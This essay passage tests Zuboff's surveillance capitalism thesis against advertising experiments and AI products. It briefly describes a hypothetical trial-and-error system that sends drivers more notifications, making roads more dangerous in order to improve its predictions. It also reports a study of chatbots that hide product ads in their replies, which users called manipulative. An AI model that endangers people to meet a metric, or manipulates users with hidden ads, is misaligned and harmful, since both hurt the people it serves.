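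Shmueli and Tafti imagine a ride-sharing company that wants to sell an insurer predictions of which drivers will use its app while driving. During a trial, the company sends more notifications to the drivers it has marked as risky, which leads them to look at their phones. The predictions become more accurate, but the roads become more dangerous, the opposite of what the insurer wants. A system that learns by trial and error could arrive at this tactic without anyone intending it, if engineers set it to minimize the gap between prediction and behavior. Shmueli and Tafti do not claim to have found a company doing this.

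The same arithmetic exposes a difficulty for Zuboff. She defines economies of action as gains in certainty, but a company can earn a great deal from changing behavior without becoming any more certain about it. Suppose the nudges raise the chance of buying from 0.1 to 0.4. Sales quadruple, but even with a perfectly updated forecast the error rises from 0.09 to 0.24, because behavior is hardest to predict when the odds are near even. Most people who see an ad neither click nor buy, so successful persuasion will often make them less predictable. Advertisers will accept this because they want the incremental effect, meaning the purchases that would not have happened without the ad.

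### Two experiments on Facebook users

On the day of the US midterm elections in November 2010, Facebook tested its influence on turnout by showing about 60 million adult users a message encouraging them to vote. The message had a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had clicked it. A randomly chosen group of about 611,000 saw the message without the pictures, and another 613,000 saw no message. Robert Bond and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization*, checked the voting records of about 6 million users. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the message with their friends' pictures than among those who saw no message. The message without pictures had no measurable effect. Bond and colleagues estimated that the full message produced 60,000 votes directly and another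 280,000 indirectly, through users' friends.

The second experiment ran for a week in January 2012 and involved 689,003 users. Facebook hid some of the positive posts by friends from one group and some of the negative posts from another, and compared each with a group that had a similar number of posts hidden at random. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock (2014) published the results as *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion through Social Networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand words they wrote. The largest effects were about a fiftieth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people differ.

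Zuboff concludes from the two studies that Facebook can use "subliminal cues" to change behavior and emotions without people's awareness. That description fits the second experiment better than the first. The voting message appeared openly at the top of the page, though users did not know they were in an experiment. The emotion study altered people's feeds without telling them, but it measured the words they typed, which are an imperfect guide to how they felt. No customer paid for the result of either study, and neither study measured sales.

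### Persuasion and monopoly

The novelist and digital rights activist Cory Doctorow (2020) answered Zuboff in his book *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism*. He shares her alarm about the technology companies but thinks she has mistaken the source of their power. As Boing Boing (2020) summarized his argument, the problem is how big companies use monopoly power to control people's lives, and their supposed ability to brainwash people with AI is a distraction. The experiments partly support him, since an effect of one word in a thousand is far from mind control. Google's position in search also lets it influence people without psychological insight, because they cannot easily choose a result they never see.

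Zuboff's best reply is that small effects add up. The drugstore data scientist who told her that his prompts could move "just five percent of people" thought that was plenty. The 340,000 votes that Bond and colleagues estimated came to about 0.14 percent of the US voting-age population, and some elections are decided by smaller margins. Kramer and his coauthors likewise argued that at Facebook's size, even their smallest effect would mean hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

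But this reply concedes part of Doctorow's argument, because it depends on Facebook's size. A tiny effect matters when one company can apply it to 60 million people on the same morning. The security expert Bruce Schneier blames both surveillance and monopoly in *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (Schneier on Security, 2020), but the two call for different remedies. If regulators split Facebook into ten companies, each could still track its users and nudge them toward a purchase, as Zuboff would expect. No single owner could then try to tilt an election across the whole network, and rival companies might well push in opposite directions.

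## Testing the thesis against advertising data and AI products, 2019–2026

### Is it a new kind of capitalism?

Zuboff explains the behavior of companies as different as Google, Verizon and Amazon by their competition for behavioral data. The technology critic Evgeny Morozov thinks ordinary competition for profit explains it better. In *Capitalism's New Clothes*, a long review in The Baffler, Morozov (2019) credits her with "remarkably prescient" early articles on the social power of technology firms, but argues that her book contains several theses and proves only the least ambitious. *Capitalism's new clothes* (cristobalrn, 2021), a detailed Spanish synopsis of the review, sets out this criticism. The modest thesis describes what Google and Facebook do with people's data. The ambitious one is that surveillance capitalism has become the dominant form of capitalism, with imperatives that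 override the old ones. Morozov says Zuboff asserts the ambitious thesis without testing it against other explanations and fills the gaps with a circular argument in which surveillance capitalists act as they do because surveillance capitalism requires it.

Morozov's counterexamples are Amazon and Uber. Amazon uses data from its Kindle reader both to recommend books and to sell advertising, so it falls on both sides of Zuboff's distinction. Uber lost billions of dollars a year while investors kept it going. Morozov thinks they were funding the defeat of its competitors, and that data was one of several means to that end. His simpler theory is that technology companies want long-term profit, like any other companies, and collect data and modify behavior where that helps. If so, a company would drop behavioral prediction if something else were more profitable. Morozov suggested in 2019 that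 cloud computing or AI might one day replace targeted advertising as the main business of the digital economy.

Lucas adds that data may not be "surplus" at all, because a company can't use it up as a mill uses up grain. This weakens Zuboff's metaphor more than her complaint, since people can object to a company using their search records for advertising whatever anyone calls the data.

Lucas's argument about advertising is more serious. Google and Facebook earn most of their money from other companies' advertising budgets, so their profits depend on how well those companies are doing. He concludes that firms that depend on advertising can't drive capitalism as a whole. He also doubts that "total certainty" makes sense as a commercial goal. If a household has $100 left at the end of the month and ten advertisers have each bought a guaranteed $100 sale, nine of the guarantees are worthless.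 A platform earns more by predicting just well enough to keep all ten bidding.

Zuboff's best answer to Lucas is in a later article, *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?* (2022), which separates the tech giants' "varied individual business models" from the economic logic they share. On this view, Amazon can be a shop and Apple a phone maker while both benefit from the mass extraction of human data. She also argues that economic concentration gives these companies powers of government, which their share of total profits would not measure. This is a fair reply to Lucas about power, but it does not refute his point about profits.

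The reply also makes her theory harder to test, because if a company can belong to the surveillance capitalist order whatever it sells, its financial accounts can no longer be evidence against the theory. The book presented Apple as the company that might have led a better kind of capitalism, but in 2022 Zuboff listed it among the surveillance capitalist giants. Part of her case is that Apple and Google used their control of digital infrastructure to dictate terms to governments during the pandemic. This may well be an abuse of power, but it didn't involve selling predictions.

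Lucas also complains that Zuboff treats the state as a bystander. He points to TRW, an American company with close ties to the CIA, which in the 1970s collected data on tens of millions of consumers to sell to lenders. Zuboff's 2022 article gives governments a larger part, describing them as dependent on the companies and faulting democracies for failing to act. But it still starts from the absence of government, whereas Lucas would start from government funding and intelligence agencies.

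### Predicting a sale and causing one

Experiments can help measure how much the predictions are worth, and even a correct prediction may be worth nothing to the company that pays for it. Suppose a maker of knee braces pays $200 to advertise to 1,000 people whom a model has marked as likely buyers, and 100 of them buy. If 90 of 1,000 similar people buy without seeing the ad, the ad caused only 10 sales, which are called its incremental effect. The company paid $20 for each of those 10 sales, although dividing the $200 by all 100 sales gives $2.

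Now suppose the company could have shown the same ad to 1,000 less likely buyers, of whom 30 would buy with the ad and 10 without it. The ad would cause 20 sales at $10 each. A system that looks for probable buyers will choose the first group and report excellent results, although the company would do better to advertise to the second.

In *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2015), Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis used experiments to measure how much traffic and sales eBay's search ads added. In 2012 eBay stopped buying ads on searches for its own name at Yahoo and Microsoft but kept them at Google. About 99.5 percent of the clicks came anyway, through the free search results. eBay then switched off its other Google search ads in about 30 percent of US regional markets. Sales there barely changed, and the researchers estimated that eBay was losing 63 cents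 of every dollar it spent on such ads, though with a wide margin of error. The ads did bring in new and occasional customers, but most of the money went on ads clicked by regular customers, who would have come without them.

Facebook's advertisers did better. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized experiment with more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. The experiment estimated what advertisers would lose without offsite data, records of what people do on other companies' websites and apps. A shop supplies such data by installing a pixel, code that tells Meta, Facebook's parent company, when a visitor buys something. Meta's system can then learn which users are likely to buy and show them the shop's ads.

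Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2023) describe the experiment's two parts in their conference slides, *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers*. In one, the system looked for probable buyers as usual, but withheld the ad from a random group of them, who saw the next ad in line instead. In the other, it looked for people likely to click, an action Meta can observe on its own pages, and again withheld the ad from some of them. For each method, the researchers measured the ad's incremental effect by comparing purchases by those who saw it with purchases by those who didn't.

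The median cost of an incremental customer was $38.16 with offsite data. Without that data, it rose to $49.93, or 31 percent more, at the median loss of effectiveness. Ads that used the data also won more long-term customers per dollar, and small advertisers stood to lose the most without it. This is the best evidence that behavioral data helps to cause sales as well as predict them. It supports Zuboff's view that data from outside a platform is valuable, but the ads still worked without it, with the median advertiser winning about 24 percent fewer customers for the same money. The system that looked for clicks also used behavioral data, so the experiment does not measure what advertising would be worth without surveillance.

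The results for eBay and Meta can be reconciled because nearly everyone who typed "eBay" into a search engine already meant to visit the site, while a small clothing shop on Instagram has to find people who have never heard of it. Results also varied among Meta advertisers. In the earlier version of the study, $1,000 of advertising brought in 5 incremental customers at the tenth percentile of advertisers and 190 at the ninetieth.

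Pixels also complicate Zuboff's account of who takes people's data. *PixelConfig* (2026) used archived web pages to trace how 18,000 health websites and a comparison group of 10,000 leading sites set up Meta's pixel between 2017 and 2024. The pixel can report about 20 standard events, such as page views, additions to a cart and purchases, and site owners can define more. Meta has recently added settings that restrict what it receives. A clinic or shop therefore has to choose to install the pixel, and has some say over what Meta learns. Its visitors have little say, much as Zuboff argues.

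### What a cookie is worth to a website

Publishers, the websites that sell ad space, want to know instead whether tracking raises the price of that space. Two studies from 2019 reached very different conclusions.

*Online Tracking and Publishers' Revenues* (Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti, 2019) analyzed millions of ad sales on the websites of one large media company. MediaPost dates the sales to one week in May 2016. The study compared visitors who had a cookie that let advertisers follow them from site to site with visitors who did not, adjusting statistically for differences between the two groups. A cookie raised the publisher's revenue by about 4 percent, or $0.00008 per ad.

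Google's researchers got a far larger figure. In *Effect of disabling third-party cookies on publisher revenue*, Ravichandran and Korula (2019) switched off personalized ads for a small, randomly chosen share of users over 96 days. Among the 500 largest publishers using Google's system, revenue from these users fell by 52 percent on average. This means users were worth 108 percent more with cookies than without, which is the figure to compare with the 4 percent. Google sells targeted advertising and had an obvious interest in the answer, but random assignment is a better method than statistical adjustment.

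Auction theory allows for both results. Suppose half a site's visitors have sore knees and half are runners. A brace maker would pay $4 per thousand views to reach the first group, a shoe company would pay $4 for the second, and neither wants the other's customers. The winner pays the second-highest bid.

- Without tracking, each company bids $2, because half the views are useless to it, and the site earns $2.
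- With tracking, each company is the only bidder for its own group, and the site earns nothing beyond any minimum price it has set.
- With tracking and two companies of each kind, rivals bid each other up and the site earns $4.

Tracking can wipe out a publisher's revenue or double it, depending on how many advertisers want to reach the same person. Marotta and colleagues may have studied a publisher whose visitors attracted little competition among advertisers. Ravichandran and Korula similarly noted that one company's sites may not be typical.

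Google's design also has a weakness, because only a small share of users lost their cookies and advertisers could spend the same money on everyone else. The experiment measures what an untracked user is worth when most others can be tracked, but it can't show what would happen if tracking ended for everybody. Ravichandran and Korula thought that if that happened, advertisers might move money away from websites altogether, which would make the loss worse. But the money might also stay, since other sites would have no tracked users to spend it on.

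Newer evidence suggests that the losses can be temporary. In September 2020, Apple began blocking third-party cookies, which are used to track people across websites, in all iPhone browsers. *Privacy Interventions and Publishers' Revenues* (Kircher, Grossman and colleagues, 2026) compared the prices of ads shown on iPhones and Android phones, using 100,000 randomly selected ads a month from January 2020. The iPhone price fell and then recovered. Prices also rose for a time on desktop computers, where advertisers could still track people. The researchers had no data on total revenue, so they could not rule out that publishers sold fewer ads at the same price.

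Kircher and colleagues think ad prices on iPhones recovered because the industry found other ways to track people. If so, Apple's change cost publishers little partly because it gave users little protection. The recovery doesn't show that publishers never needed tracking.

More kinds of data do not necessarily bring in more money either. *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers* (2023) used records of 35.5 million tracked ad views to estimate what additional categories of data were worth. The additional categories raised the ad price substantially for only about 2 percent of users, and the average gain was close to zero. One explanation, as in the example above, is that few advertisers want to reach the same person. Zuboff's economies of scope may therefore benefit some advertisers without benefiting the websites that show the ads.

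### AI products, link by link

In December 2025, Zuboff told El País that AI "is surveillance capitalism continuing to evolve and expand". Her own definition of surveillance capitalism fits only some AI products.

Training on web text fits only the start of Zuboff's chain. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge body of writing, most of which its authors never offered for that purpose. In her terms, AI companies have treated human expression as free raw material. But the model predicts words, and nobody is buying a prediction of what a particular person will do. The writing is also not left over from a service the AI company provided to the people who wrote it. Morozov's criticism fits better. He asked why Google's use of its users' data should trouble people more than its use of content made by non-users.

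Paid subscriptions fit Zuboff's thesis even less well. A person who pays a monthly fee for a chatbot is a customer, and if the company uses the chats only to improve the model, it is following the behavioral value reinvestment cycle of Google's early years. Morozov thought this kind of change in business model was possible. But companies can also track customers who pay, as Verizon did when it monitored its customers' browsing.

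Meta's AI assistant fits every step of Zuboff's account. In October 2025, Meta announced that from December 16 it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and ads they see, in most of the countries where it operates. Someone who chats about hiking might get ads for boots. Meta uses data from the conversation for more than answering the person, its models predict what the person will respond to, and advertisers pay for the result. Meta said it would not use conversations about health, religion, politics and some other subjects to choose ads. A question about a sore knee should therefore not affect the ads someone sees, but a question about running shoes might.

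EMARKETER's *Meta expands use of off-site data to personalize feeds* reports that Meta has started using people's activity on other companies' sites to shape its AI's answers as well as their feeds. Meta is removing a setting that let users disconnect that activity, but another setting lets them refuse the use of that activity for feeds and AI responses.

ChatGPT started with subscriptions and added advertising later. In January 2026 OpenAI announced a test of ads in the United States for people using the free version or Go, its cheapest paid plan. It said ads would be labeled and kept separate from the answers, advertisers would not see conversations, and no ads would appear near subjects such as health and politics. An ad chosen only by the topic of the current chat resembles the ads that made Google rich before 2004. When the test began in February, OpenAI said it could also choose ads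 using past chats and earlier responses to ads, which is closer to the personal profiling Zuboff describes. Her definition still covers the service even though OpenAI, like Google, keeps the data from advertisers.

Google's AI answers are the simplest case. Since October 2024, Google has placed ads in some of the AI summaries above its search results, matching them to both the query and the summary. This is the business Zuboff described, with ads now placed in machine-written text.

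A chatbot could also put the ad inside its answer, where people may not notice it. Brian Tang and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in *GenAI Advertising* (2024). They gave 179 people a chatbot with no ads, one that worked personalized product suggestions into its replies without saying so, or one that labeled such suggestions as ads. People had trouble spotting the ads, and they rated the replies with unlabeled ads more highly. After learning about the ads, participants called them manipulative and intrusive. This is some of the most direct evidence for Zuboff's fear of influence that people don't notice. However, the experiment did not measure whether anyone bought anything, and OpenAI and Meta have not described their ads as working this way.

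### The call for abolition

Zuboff no longer thinks regulation can fix the problem. In the 2022 article, she argued that governments must abolish the extraction of data because harms such as disinformation grow out of it. *They steal our data, they steal our democracy* (Zuboff, 2026), her July 2026 essay in El País, compares the task to ending child labor and slavery. Its headline calls the companies' leaders "totalitarians-for-profit", which seems at odds with her book, where she carefully distinguished their power from totalitarianism.

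Zuboff will continue the argument in her next book, which Profile Books, her British publisher, has listed without a title for March 18, 2027. According to the listing, surveillance capitalism rests on the idea that predictions of behavior can be sold "like tons of wheat or barrels of oil". The Meta study makes that comparison doubtful because the same amount spent on advertising brought some companies about 40 times as many customers as others, while a bushel of wheat is worth much the same to every miller.

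The evidence on Apple gives Zuboff some support. If blocking one method of tracking only leads companies to look for another, piecemeal rules will keep failing, and a ban on the whole practice looks more reasonable. But Kircher and colleagues also review a case in which companies had no way around the rules. After YouTube stopped targeting advertising to children, creators made considerably fewer videos for children. A ban would probably also reduce what other free services offer if they cannot find another source of income, and Wernerfelt and colleagues' results suggest that it would hurt small advertisers more than large ones.
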